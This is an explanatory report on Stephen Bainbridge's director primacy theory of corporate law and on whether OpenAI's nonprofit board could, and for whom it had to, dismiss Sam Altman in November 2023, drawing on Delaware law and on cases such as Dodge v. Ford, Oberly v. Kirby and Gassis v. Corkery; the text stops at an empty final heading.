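# Stephen Bainbridge's corporate law theory and nonprofit control of OpenAI

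## Who Stephen Bainbridge is, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023

Stephen M. Bainbridge is a professor of corporate law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He originated director primacy, the theory that a company's board of directors, rather than its shareholders, has the power to make decisions but must use it to benefit the shareholders. OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, ran its business from 2019 to 2025 through a company that a nonprofit board controlled. A nonprofit board has the independence from shareholders that Bainbridge's theory defends, but it can't serve the purpose that boards have under the theory, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to benefit. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later OpenAI announced a deal to bring him back.

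### Bainbridge's career and writing

Bainbridge earned a master's degree in chemistry before he studied law. He graduated from the University of Virginia's law school in 1985, taught at the University of Illinois from 1988 to 1996, and has been on the UCLA faculty since 1997, according to his UCLA School of Law faculty page, *Stephen M. Bainbridge*. He holds the William D. Warren chair and teaches business associations, advanced corporation law, and mergers and acquisitions. The school credits him with 20 books and more than 100 law review articles. The books include several textbooks he keeps revising, such as *Corporate Law*, which reached its fifth edition in 2025.

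Bainbridge's other works develop a long argument about how corporations should be run and for whose benefit. In 1993 he published a defence of what he then called the shareholder wealth maximization norm, the rule that directors of a business corporation should aim at the long-run financial gain of its shareholders. "Why a Board?" (2002) examined decision-making by groups, and "Director Primacy: The Means and Ends of Corporate Governance" followed in 2003. He then wrote two books on corporate governance, *The New Corporate Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008) and *Corporate Governance After the Financial Crisis* (2012). *Outsourcing the Board* (2018), written with M. Todd Henderson, proposes that companies hire outside firms to do the work of directors. *The Profit Motive* (2023) returns to the subject of his 1993 work and defends shareholder value maximization against those who want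 companies to serve other groups as well.

Other scholars cite this work heavily. Gregory Sisk and Brian Leiter, who rank American law professors by citations, placed him third in corporate and securities law for 2013–2017 and again for 2016–2020, and fourth in corporate law for 2019–2023. Some of the attention comes from people who want to correct him. The *Michigan Law Review* published a full review essay on *The Profit Motive*, titled *Beyond Profit Motives*. In the autumn of 2026, the law professors Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman answered his 2025 article on whether companies are deserting Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American corporations and OpenAI's nonprofit. Bainbridge had concluded that the departures posed little serious threat. In their abstract, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), Edwards and Chatman agree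 with much of his analysis but see new signs of erosion since his article went to print.

He has also long written for a wider public. The *ABA Journal*, the American Bar Association's magazine, named his former blog, ProfessorBainbridge.com, one of its top 100 law blogs five times between 2007 and 2012. He now blogs at BainbridgeOnCorporations.com and contributes to Columbia Law School's blog on corporations. One of his posts there, *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (Bainbridge, 2026), discusses the licensed private warships of the War of 1812. In May 2026 he appeared on a podcast of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a research network. According to the episode summary, ECGI's *The Law of Corporate Governing with Stephen Bainbridge and Roy Shapira*, he argued that the law requires shareholder value maximization and should require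 it.

The research for this report turned up no text in which Bainbridge discusses OpenAI, including the firing, the nonprofit board, Elon Musk's lawsuit and the 2025 restructuring. None of the books and law review articles on his UCLA list has OpenAI in its title, and the podcast summary does not mention it. He may well have commented on it elsewhere, such as on his blogs. The following sections therefore attribute to him only what he states in a named text, and those texts concern business corporations in general. Any application of his theory to OpenAI is marked as an inference, and he might reject it.

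### Fiduciary duty and the nonprofit corporation

Jackson (2026), in *Fewer shareholder rights means we need more fiduciary duties*, explains that a fiduciary is someone who acts on behalf of another person and whom the law expects to pursue that person's interests. For example, a trustee who manages a child's inheritance is a fiduciary. Directors are fiduciaries too, because they control an organisation and money that do not belong to them. Their fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act with care and with loyalty to the organisation and its purpose. This means that they must inform themselves and pay attention before they decide, and put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. For nonprofits, lawyers often add a duty of obedience, which holds directors to the organisation's purpose. The law firm Rimon (2026) included this duty when one of its partners commented on the OpenAI dispute.

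A nonprofit corporation has a charitable purpose and no owners entitled to its profits. It may sell things and take in more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its purpose rather than pay it out as dividends. In return, it gets benefits such as exemption from tax.

OpenAI's stated purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likens the commitment to a contract that OpenAI made with California and Delaware, but notes that the mission is broad enough to cover any number of activities, investments and structures. That breadth gives directors a lot of discretion. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2019 that the goal was not to be the ones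 who build AGI but to make sure it goes well for the world, and the company said something similar in May 2023. On that reading, the directors could serve the mission by holding a product back, or even letting a competitor build AGI first. A board that had to aim at shareholders' gain would find either choice much harder to justify.

The main difference between the two kinds of board is whom, or what, the directors serve. In most other respects the law treats them alike. As the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), its commentary on the firing, Delaware applies most of its general corporation statute to nonprofits, and its courts judge nonprofit directors' duties by standards they developed for business corporations.

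### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Training large AI models soon required more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a limit, and anything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

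The nonprofit kept full control of the business. Its directors chose their own successors rather than being elected by investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion. An article in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, lists further safeguards. The directors owed their fiduciary duties to the mission of safe AGI. A majority of them had to be independent, which OpenAI defined as holding no equity in it. The board alone would determine when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft had rights only to technology that came before that point, so such a finding would have cut it off from anything later.

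The duty to the mission also applied to the business arm. When OpenAI introduced the capped-profit company, it stated that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles. The operating agreement of the later business entity also put the charitable mission above all else, according to Not For Private Gain, an open-letter campaign that opposed the later restructuring. OpenAI warned investors that they would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and that the company might never make a profit, as Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* reports.

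Venture investors usually expect board seats and a say over major decisions in return for their money. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, contrasts the structures of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic with this usual startup model. Altman offered OpenAI's structure as a reason for the public to trust the company. He told Bloomberg in June 2023 that no one person should be trusted with AI, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

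On paper, the investors and staff had almost no control, but they had a great deal at stake. By the time of the firing, the business was valued at $80–90 billion, and the *Daily Journal* article asks what it means for a nonprofit that employees and outside investors had come to depend on that valuation. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the nonprofit specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warn that if OpenAI fails to follow the rules for charities, the business companies may put their own pursuit of profit ahead of the nonprofit purpose. (Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz work at Bainbridge's law school.) The three looked to government authorities to watch for this danger, but the first test came from inside the company.

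### 17 to 22 November 2023

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. They had a majority of four once Sutskever joined them.

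On Friday 17 November the four directors removed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Brockman, then chairman, took no part in the meeting, according to Fan and Nguyen's article in Harvard's law and technology journal. The board removed him as chairman but meant to keep him as an employee, and by that afternoon he had resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

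The announcement gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated, and other explanations spread at once. News reports from the same day, which Tsai (2023) collected on his blog, described arguments among employees over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. The board did not mention safety in its statement. It complained about the information Altman had given it, as directors of any company might complain about a chief executive, whatever the company's purpose.

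Toner gave some of the missing detail under oath two and a half years later, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. She testified that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, not from management, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described this as part of a wider pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. Staff and investors had heard none of this in November 2023. Toner's account may be biased, since she voted for the dismissal, but it fits the reason the board gave on the day, and the launch was a significant event for a board not to know about.

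By Saturday 18 November, investors were pressing for Altman's return. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

OpenAI's employees responded on Monday 20 November with an open letter to the board. The signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. About 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public that morning, and more than 700 had signed by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's action. A Microsoft executive then said that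 OpenAI employees could join Microsoft at the same compensation.

That offer changed the board's position more than any legal argument could have. The directors still had every formal power they had held on Friday, but the nonprofit's main asset was a business that consisted largely of its staff, and nearly all of the staff could now move elsewhere without losing pay. Loyalty to Altman and concern for the value of their own stakes both gave employees reason to sign the letter, and it is hard to establish how much each mattered.

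On 22 November OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, in a post that Willison (2023) preserved on his blog. The new initial board would be Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not at first get theirs back. In *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*, Laird (2023) reported that the new board became official at the end of the month and that Microsoft received a non-voting seat.

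In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the directors appeared to have lost their seats because they had tried to do their core duty, which suggested that the nonprofit was subordinate to the business. The events give this reading considerable support, since investors and staff prevailed over a board majority that had the authority to act. The reading is weaker as a claim about the legal structure, which did not change that week. The nonprofit still controlled the business, its directors still owed their duties to the mission, and no investor had a vote on the board.

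## Bainbridge's theory: directors decide, and they decide for shareholders

In his 2003 article "Director Primacy: The Means and Ends of Corporate Governance", Bainbridge sorts theories of the corporation by who makes the decisions (the means) and whose interests should guide them (the ends). Theories of the means range from shareholder primacy, in which directors are the shareholders' stewards or agents, to managerialism, in which professional managers run the company and directors are figureheads. The proposed ends range from making shareholders richer to serving everyone with a stake in the company, including employees, customers and local communities. Under director primacy, the board makes the decisions and should make them for the shareholders' benefit.

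### Why authority sits with a board

Bainbridge starts from the economic view of a company as a web of contracts among the people who supply what it needs, such as capital from investors, labour from employees and credit from banks. On this view, shareholders do not own the company. Unlike many scholars who share the view, Bainbridge does not treat directors as the shareholders' agents. He places the board at the centre of the web and likens it to a Platonic guardian, one of the rulers in Plato's *Republic* who govern for the good of others without taking orders from them.

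His case for a central authority comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who compared two ways for a group to make decisions. People with similar information and interests can decide by consensus, as three partners in a small shop might. When information and interests differ, consensus becomes slow and expensive, and the group does better if a central body makes decisions that bind everyone. A large company clearly fits the second case. It may have many thousands of shareholders, most of whom know little about its operations and have little reason to learn more, since each would have to do all the research for a tiny share of the benefit. In a 2006 passage that Dent (2008) quotes in *Academics in Wonderland*, Bainbridge calls this central power of command "the essential characteristic" of corporate governance.

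Arrow's argument supports a central authority, but that authority could be a single person. "Why a Board?" (2002) uses research on how groups decide to argue for a board instead. Groups tend to beat their average member at problems that call for judgement, because members pool what they know and catch one another's mistakes. Directors can also supervise the top manager, who has no superior in the hierarchy, and watch each other. Groups have weaknesses too, such as members who keep quiet about their doubts to preserve harmony.

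In *Long-Term Bias and Director Primacy* (2020), Bainbridge applies this reasoning to overconfident chief executives. He responds to the law professors Michal Barzuza and Eric Talley, who had studied chief executives at Yahoo, AOL and the truck maker Navistar. Each had stuck to a long-term plan as evidence mounted that other uses of the money would earn more. Bainbridge suspects that these executives may simply have been bad at their jobs. But he accepts that managers can be overconfident and argues that directors are the right people to restrain them. Telling managers to be careful does little good. It works better to make them anticipate objections, compare their plan with the results of similar projects elsewhere, and give them quick feedback. Outside directors can insist on these steps because, unlike hired consultants, they have formal power over management.

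American law largely matches the theory's claim that directors decide. Delaware's corporation statute puts a company's business under its board's direction, and some judges have adopted Bainbridge's term. One Delaware court opinion quotes an earlier statement that director primacy "remains the centerpiece of Delaware law", even when there is a controlling shareholder. That statement doesn't settle whom the directors must serve.

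### The business judgment rule

In *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine* (2004), Bainbridge describes authority and accountability as the defining tension of corporate law, because more of one means less of the other. A board with final authority may misuse it. But Bainbridge argues, again following Arrow, that if a court could review every board decision and replace those it disliked, the court would hold the final authority and the board could only make proposals. The question of who supervises the decision-maker would then arise again, this time about the court. He therefore wants courts to step in only when there is evidence of serious self-dealing or something similar.

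Under the business judgment rule, courts do not review a board decision made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. A director whose ordinary carelessness leads to a bad business decision is usually not liable, whereas a driver whose ordinary carelessness causes a crash has to pay for the damage. Lawyers agree on this but disagree about how the rule works. Some judges treat it as a lenient standard of review. They examine the decision itself, and hold directors liable only for something worse than negligence, such as recklessness. Bainbridge treats the rule as a doctrine of abstention, under which a judge does not examine the merits of the decision. The judge asks only whether the conditions for deference are present, and the case ends if the plaintiff cannot show that one is missing.

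The choice between these readings affects how lawsuits end. If judges look at the merits, even leniently, more cases will survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial, and directors will pay more to settle them. Bainbridge complained in 2004 that the Delaware Supreme Court was moving toward reviewing the merits.

His textbook chapter *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* illustrates abstention with *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an Illinois case from 1968. Philip Wrigley was president and 80% owner of the company behind the Chicago Cubs baseball team. The team lost money every year from 1961 to 1965, and Wrigley refused to install the lights it needed to play at night. Shlensky, a minority shareholder, sued. He alleged that Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood, and that the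 other directors went along with him. The court dismissed the case because Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. It suggested that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the company in the long run, but said it was not ruling that the decision was correct. Bainbridge thinks the court could have left out the speculation about the neighbourhood.

Bainbridge also gives a more practical reason for deference, that judges know little about business. In his 2020 article he concedes that this cannot fully explain the rule, and he adds in a footnote that it applies less to Delaware's judges, who specialise in such cases. His defence of the rule therefore rests mainly on his argument about authority. Julian Velasco, another corporate law scholar, instead defends the rule as a prudent policy that, in the particular setting of business, advances the interests of the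 people directors serve. He thinks deference is justified only if it has that result, and he warns against copying the rule into other areas of fiduciary law.

### Shareholder value maximization and *Dodge v. Ford*

Bainbridge's argument about ends depends on the different claims people have on a company. Employees, suppliers and lenders are mostly entitled to fixed amounts, and shareholders get what remains. Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year and owes $90 million to everyone else, leaving $10 million for shareholders. If its income falls by 5%, the others still receive their $90 million, but shareholders get only $5 million. Shareholders therefore have the strongest reason to care how well the company does overall. In the 2003 article, Bainbridge argues that if all these groups could bargain in advance, they would agree to have directors work for shareholders, because the others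 can more easily protect themselves through their contracts.

He also worries that directors who are allowed to serve employees, customers or the public as well as shareholders can justify whatever they prefer, including what benefits themselves, because nearly any decision helps somebody. A single goal makes it easier to tell when they have failed.

Bainbridge accepts that directors can maximize shareholder value while favouring employees or customers over shareholders' short-term interests, if this adds to long-term gains. He does not think directors should always favour the long term. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in a year is worth about 91 cents today, so a quick project can be worth more than a slow one with a larger nominal return. Delaware's courts leave the choice of time horizon to the board.

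The best-known case on the subject is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford owned 58% of the company and dominated its board. In 1916 he announced that the company would stop paying large special dividends, although it had a surplus of about $112 million. He planned to build a huge new plant and cut the price of his cars. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% and had started a rival car company, sued for a dividend and tried to stop the expansion. Ford spoke of employing more people and spreading the benefits of industry, not of making more money for shareholders, and he gave the court the impression that he thought shareholders had already made enough.

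The court said that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion, reasoning that judges are not business experts. *Dodge* supports both halves of Bainbridge's theory. The judges deferred to the board on how to run the business, but intervened when the controlling shareholder appeared to reject its purpose.

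Lynn Stout, Bainbridge's colleague at UCLA and later the leading critic of shareholder value maximization, wanted law professors to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. In *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey 2008), a debate with Jonathan Macey of Yale, she argued that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule people draw from the case, and that economic theory now also weighs against it. A common objection is that the case's famous sentence is dicta, a remark that was not necessary to the court's decision and so does not bind later courts. Innov8social (2011), a blog on social enterprise, connects this objection with Stout. Her view also draws on team production, a theory she developed with the law professor Margaret Blair. In this theory, as in Bainbridge's, the board is largely free of shareholder control, but it uses that freedom to balance the interests of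 everyone who contributes to the company.

Bainbridge (2022) replied to Stout in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, whose title reverses hers, and concluded that the case was good law in 1919 and still is. In a shorter version on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2022), he grants that she was right to focus on the case because it has had great influence in classrooms and scholarship. The dicta objection is weaker than it looks, because the court ordered a company to pay out money that its board wanted to keep, and that order is hard to explain without some view of what the board was supposed to use the money for. The order can also be explained more narrowly as protection for minority shareholders against a controlling one, but even this explanation depends on the minority having had a right to have the company run for profit.

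A Michigan case could not settle the matter for companies under Delaware law. In *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, Miller (2023) supports Bainbridge with Delaware decisions, including *Unocal*, a 1985 takeover case. He finds it shocking that eminent professors still call the law unclear.

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, committed itself to delivering value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, and presented this as a move away from shareholder primacy. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?* (Lipton 2024), a review of Bainbridge's book-length defence of shareholder value maximization, *The Profit Motive*, opens with this statement. Such a statement does not change companies' legal duties, but it may have some effect on how directors behave because courts give directors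 so much discretion.

### A duty that courts rarely enforce

Ford probably lost because of the reasons he gave for his plan. He had respectable business reasons for it: a bigger plant and a loyal workforce would strengthen his hold on the market, and a smaller dividend would deprive the Dodge brothers of money for their competing company. If he had said he was trying to strengthen his hold on the market, the business judgment rule would probably have protected him. Wrigley did not need to give a business reason, because the court supplied one for him.

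Director primacy gives directors the power to decide and a duty to serve shareholders, but a court that abstains from reviewing their decisions will not check whether they fulfilled that duty. A board can therefore spend money on a social cause with little risk if it can plausibly connect the spending to long-run profit. Bainbridge acknowledges this gap between duty and enforcement, quoting Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, who describes a "relatively strong standard of conduct" together with weak enforcement through litigation.

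The duty to serve shareholders' interests has some force, mainly against directors who openly pursue another aim, though courts enforce it so rarely that critics can reasonably ask whether it is a legal duty at all. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled on a dispute over craigslist, a classified-advertising site that charged for very few of its listings and saw itself as a community service. Its two controlling shareholders had adopted a defensive plan against eBay, a minority shareholder, partly to preserve that culture after their deaths. The court struck down the plan, holding that people who choose the form of a for-profit corporation must accept the duties that come with it.

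Founders who want a different aim can choose a legal form that permits one, such as a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Bainbridge's premises seem to give reasons both to accept such companies and to worry about them, though this is an inference from his general theory. If a company is a web of contracts, investors who buy shares in one with a declared social mission have agreed to that mission, so he would have little reason to call the arrangement illegitimate. But his warning about directors with several goals would apply to these companies more than to any others, because their directors have to weigh competing interests.

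He has been more explicit about attempts to bring social goals into ordinary companies through the courts. *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware decision, established that directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor whether their company obeys the law. Some lawyers want to extend this duty to environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks, such as a company's exposure to climate change. The title of Bainbridge's 2022 article, "Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending it to ESG Oversight", shows that he objects to both the original decision and the extension. The objection fits his view of judges, who would have to assess how well a board had handled risks that are often much harder to define than a breach of law.

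His position does not appear to have changed much since 2003. He titled a 2025 paper "Board-Centric Contractarianism", combining the contract view of the company with a board at its centre, and he took the same view of directors' duties on the 2026 podcast.

### Bebchuk and Dent on the power of boards

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School agrees with Bainbridge that companies should be run for shareholders, but he wants shareholders to have more power to ensure this. He worries above all that directors answer to nobody. Delaware Litigation's *Prof. Bainbridge's Corporate Theories Profiled* (2007) treats the two men as leaders of opposing camps. The introduction to the *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance* (2014) connects Bebchuk's approach with federal reforms designed to empower shareholders. Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian proposed a rule to help bidders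 win a takeover through a shareholder vote when the board opposes it. Bainbridge objected that they had assumed, without proving it, that shareholders should make the final decision.

Bainbridge also asked in 2006 why, if more shareholder power made companies more valuable, investors did not already demand it and pay more for shares that carried it. He has since argued for reducing shareholders' existing influence. In the 2020 article he supports letting companies opt out of the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals to a vote. He would also make activist investors disclose more about their motives and holdings, and would regulate or perhaps ban "golden leashes", payments from activists to the directors they nominate. He argues that directors who receive these payments are likely to be loyal to the hedge fund that pays them.

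The evidence on activists is less favourable to Bainbridge. Barzuza and Talley cite research finding that companies' return on assets rose by more than 2% on average in the five years after activists intervened. They also cite findings that activism lowers research spending but raises the number of patents. Bainbridge's concern about conflicts of interest may be justified in particular cases, but these averages suggest that outside pressure often helps companies.

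George Dent of Case Western Reserve University argues that the chief executive dominates the board in most public companies, so what Bainbridge calls director primacy is really "CEO primacy". He also doubts that the market corrects the problem. A manager who owns 1% of a company and takes an extra dollar from it loses one cent as a shareholder, while the other shareholders lose 99 cents. The threat of bankruptcy or a hostile takeover limits such taking only when it becomes extreme.

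Dent also finds a contradiction in Bainbridge's argument that shareholders know too little to supervise directors, since Bainbridge relies on the same investors to judge governance rules and price shares accordingly. A few well-informed professional traders can move a share price even if most shareholders know nothing, which gives Bainbridge a partial answer. But those professionals could presumably also vote intelligently, which weakens his case for limiting shareholders' role.

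The charge that boards are passive is the more damaging one. Stewart (2009), in *Bainbridge's The New Corporate Governance (In Context)*, argues that if boards remain rubber stamps, director primacy amounts to little more than managerialism. Bainbridge's best reply is that boards have changed, since stock exchanges now require a majority of independent directors and large companies commonly have only one or two insiders on the board. This shows that directors are formally independent, but not that they use their power. AOL's chief executive fired a finance chief who had become sceptical of his favourite project, and Navistar's chief executive dismissed employees who voiced doubts. Both boards had the authority to stop this, but in the cases Barzuza and Talley describe, hedge funds stepped in instead.

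## Whether the nonprofit board could fire Altman, and whom it had to serve

### The legal power to dismiss him

OpenAI's directors did not need investors' consent to dismiss Altman. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the founding document filed with the state) provides otherwise. Section 141(j) extends this rule to nonstock corporations, which issue no shares, including OpenAI's nonprofit. The bylaws or the board set how long officers such as a chief executive serve.

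Altman was also a director, and in a business corporation shareholders vote to remove directors. For corporations without shareholders, section 114 of the Delaware Code replaces "stockholders" with "members" in much of the statute, and section 141 does the same for its own rules on directors. Some nonprofits have members who are not on the board. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, OpenAI's certificate made the directors its only members, so only directors could remove a director. The statute's default rule lets a majority of members remove a director without giving a reason, and four of OpenAI's six members acted against Altman.

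Investors had put their money into businesses below the nonprofit in OpenAI's structure. According to Aprill and colleagues, the nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which ran both the partnership in which staff and outside investors held stakes and the company in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors in the partnership signed an agreement accepting the nonprofit board's control. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did. He then called for changes to OpenAI's governance, which suggests that Microsoft had no right to be consulted.

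Tax law gave OpenAI a further reason to keep investors out of such decisions. Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law, explains that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) settled on a control test in the 1990s, after many nonprofit hospitals combined with for-profit chains. The IRS presumes that a joint venture serves charitable purposes if the charity controls it, and that it does not if the business partner has too much control. A Microsoft veto over the choice of chief executive would therefore have counted against OpenAI's structure. Leff regards the board's authority to remove Altman over Microsoft's objection as the clearest evidence that the structure was legally proper.

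### How far a court would have reviewed the decision

Directors can have the power to make a decision and still breach their fiduciary duty in making it. The leading Delaware case on charities is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1991. It began as a family quarrel over a foundation. Fred Kirby, the foundation's only surviving member, secretly made his wife and four children members in 1984. When his three siblings on the board found out, they tried to change the bylaws to make the directors the members, and Fred's family voted them off the board. Delaware's attorney general also challenged a share swap between the foundation and Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired.

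The attorney general wanted the court to judge the swap under trust law, which forbids almost all deals in which trustees have a personal interest. The court refused, because a donor who sets up a corporation instead of a trust has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law. It upheld the swap as fair and left Fred's family in control. It held that judges cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by those who run a charity, just as they cannot for a business. But those who run a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". A decision that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, or jeopardises the assets, is outside the corporation's powers.

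Lawyers sometimes leave out this second part. Foley & Lardner's commentary on the firing, first published in LegalTech News, quotes *Oberly* to support the claim that nonprofit directors' duties are measured by for-profit standards. The quoted sentence describes what Fred's siblings had accepted, not the court's own rule, which combines business standards with the special duty.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Gassis v. Corkery* (2014) is a closer match for Altman's dismissal, though on a much smaller scale. The Sudan Relief Fund had raised more than $25 million over 15 years with Bishop Macram Gassis as its public face, and it was named after him for most of that time. In 2013 the directors voted him off the board. He argued that removing him was a breach of duty because his name was essential to the charity. The judge applied *Oberly* and disagreed, writing that weighing the loss of the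 bishop's name against the harm of keeping him was "precisely the type of business decision the board is charged with making". The directors had been far from open about their plans, but the judge found that they had acted for the people the charity served rather than for themselves.

By the same reasoning, OpenAI's directors would have had a good defence under the business judgment rule. Foley & Lardner's lawyers see no sign that any of them stood to gain personally, unless their main aim was to entrench themselves. The lawyers are less sure that the board was well enough informed. It left Brockman out of its deliberations, appointed two interim chief executives in quick succession, and apparently disregarded a pending sale of employees' shares. It is also unclear whether the board consulted independent advisers. Delaware courts look favourably on boards that do, but do not require it. In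 *Oberly*, the court excused directors who never asked an investment bank whether the swap was fair, because they had good grounds for thinking the alternatives were worse.

The duty to protect assets is a harder problem for the board, because firing Altman endangered the charity's main asset, its business. *Gassis* supports the directors, since the risk of losing a valuable asset did not by itself make the bishop's removal a breach. But the bishop's charity could carry on without him, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Neither case settles what directors should do if they can protect the charity's assets only by giving up some of its goals.

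### A duty to a purpose

OpenAI's directors seem to have thought the goals came first. According to the employees' open letter, the directors told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission.

Aprill and colleagues give the legal case for this order of priorities. They write that directors owe their duties to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes", and that those purposes were also meant to guide the businesses below it. The directors seemed worried that they were losing the ability to supervise Altman and to tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. Aprill and colleagues conclude that the directors acted responsibly if this was why they fired him. The argument holds whether or not Altman had made anything unsafe, because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it cannot check whether the organisation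 is serving its purposes.

The nonprofit's purpose was somewhat uncertain. Aprill and colleagues quote a certificate of incorporation under which OpenAI develops and distributes AI technology that "will benefit the public" and seeks to make it open source "when applicable". The open letter from Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes a broader aim, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The two may come from different versions of the document. The older wording, quoted by Aprill and colleagues, is narrower because it concerns what OpenAI does with its own technology. Neither wording mentions a return for investors.

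OpenAI's charter goes further and declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A very large group of beneficiaries is not obviously a legal obstacle. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly* that directors must manage a charity on behalf of its beneficiaries, and in *Gassis* the beneficiaries were the suffering people of Sudan. But the charter is a statement of principles, not the certificate, and it does not give each person on Earth a claim against the board. It is also much easier to check whether food and medicine reached Sudan than whether a decision about AI benefited humanity. A court would therefore probably read the phrase as a description of the charitable purpose, not as a separate duty.

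Foley & Lardner's lawyers doubt that the law lets directors put the interests of "all of humanity" first and disregard those of the subsidiary's investors and employees. Their doubt seems too strong with respect to investors, who had accepted terms that put the mission ahead of profit. Fried and Reiter find that no fiduciary duty barred the board from harming investors in OpenAI's business arm. The board still had reason to consider investors and staff, because OpenAI could not build AI without money and researchers. Directors who maximize shareholder value have a similar reason to consider employees.

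### Where director primacy fits and where it fails

Bainbridge's theory concerns business corporations, so applying it to OpenAI's nonprofit board is an inference. His argument for board authority applies well. Arrow's case for a central decision-maker rests on people having different interests and unequal information, which is certainly true of humanity as a whole, whom the nonprofit was meant to benefit. OpenAI's directors were also more independent than Bainbridge could expect any public company's board to be, since no shareholder could vote them out or sell the company to a hostile bidder.

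*Oberly* is close to Bainbridge's view of the business judgment rule, but it gives judges a larger role. A judge has to look at the substance of an action to decide whether it threatens a charity's goals, and Bainbridge wants judges to avoid reviewing substance. The court added in a footnote that judges should examine a deal with an insider more closely in a charity than in a business, even when independent directors have approved it.

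Bainbridge's account of the board's goal does not apply to a nonprofit, because it rests on the shareholders' claim to whatever is left after everyone else is paid, and nobody has that claim in a nonprofit. The theory could fit OpenAI's business arm in form if the arm was run for the nonprofit's benefit. The nonprofit was entitled to all profit above the investors' cap, which put it last in line, as shareholders are in an ordinary company. But the nonprofit needed money only as a means to its mission, and director primacy provides no goal for the nonprofit's own directors.

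This gap is serious because Bainbridge's case for trusting boards depends partly on their having a single goal, which makes failure easier to see. OpenAI's directors also had a single goal, but no share price or profit figure could show whether they were achieving it. Fried and Reiter call such directors "agents without principals" and argue that a company cannot design incentives to make them pursue such an open-ended mission. Velasco's warning against copying the business judgment rule into other areas of fiduciary law is somewhat persuasive here. Courts may defer to charity directors nearly as much as to business directors, but there is less evidence that this deference benefits the people charities serve.

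### Why the board gave way

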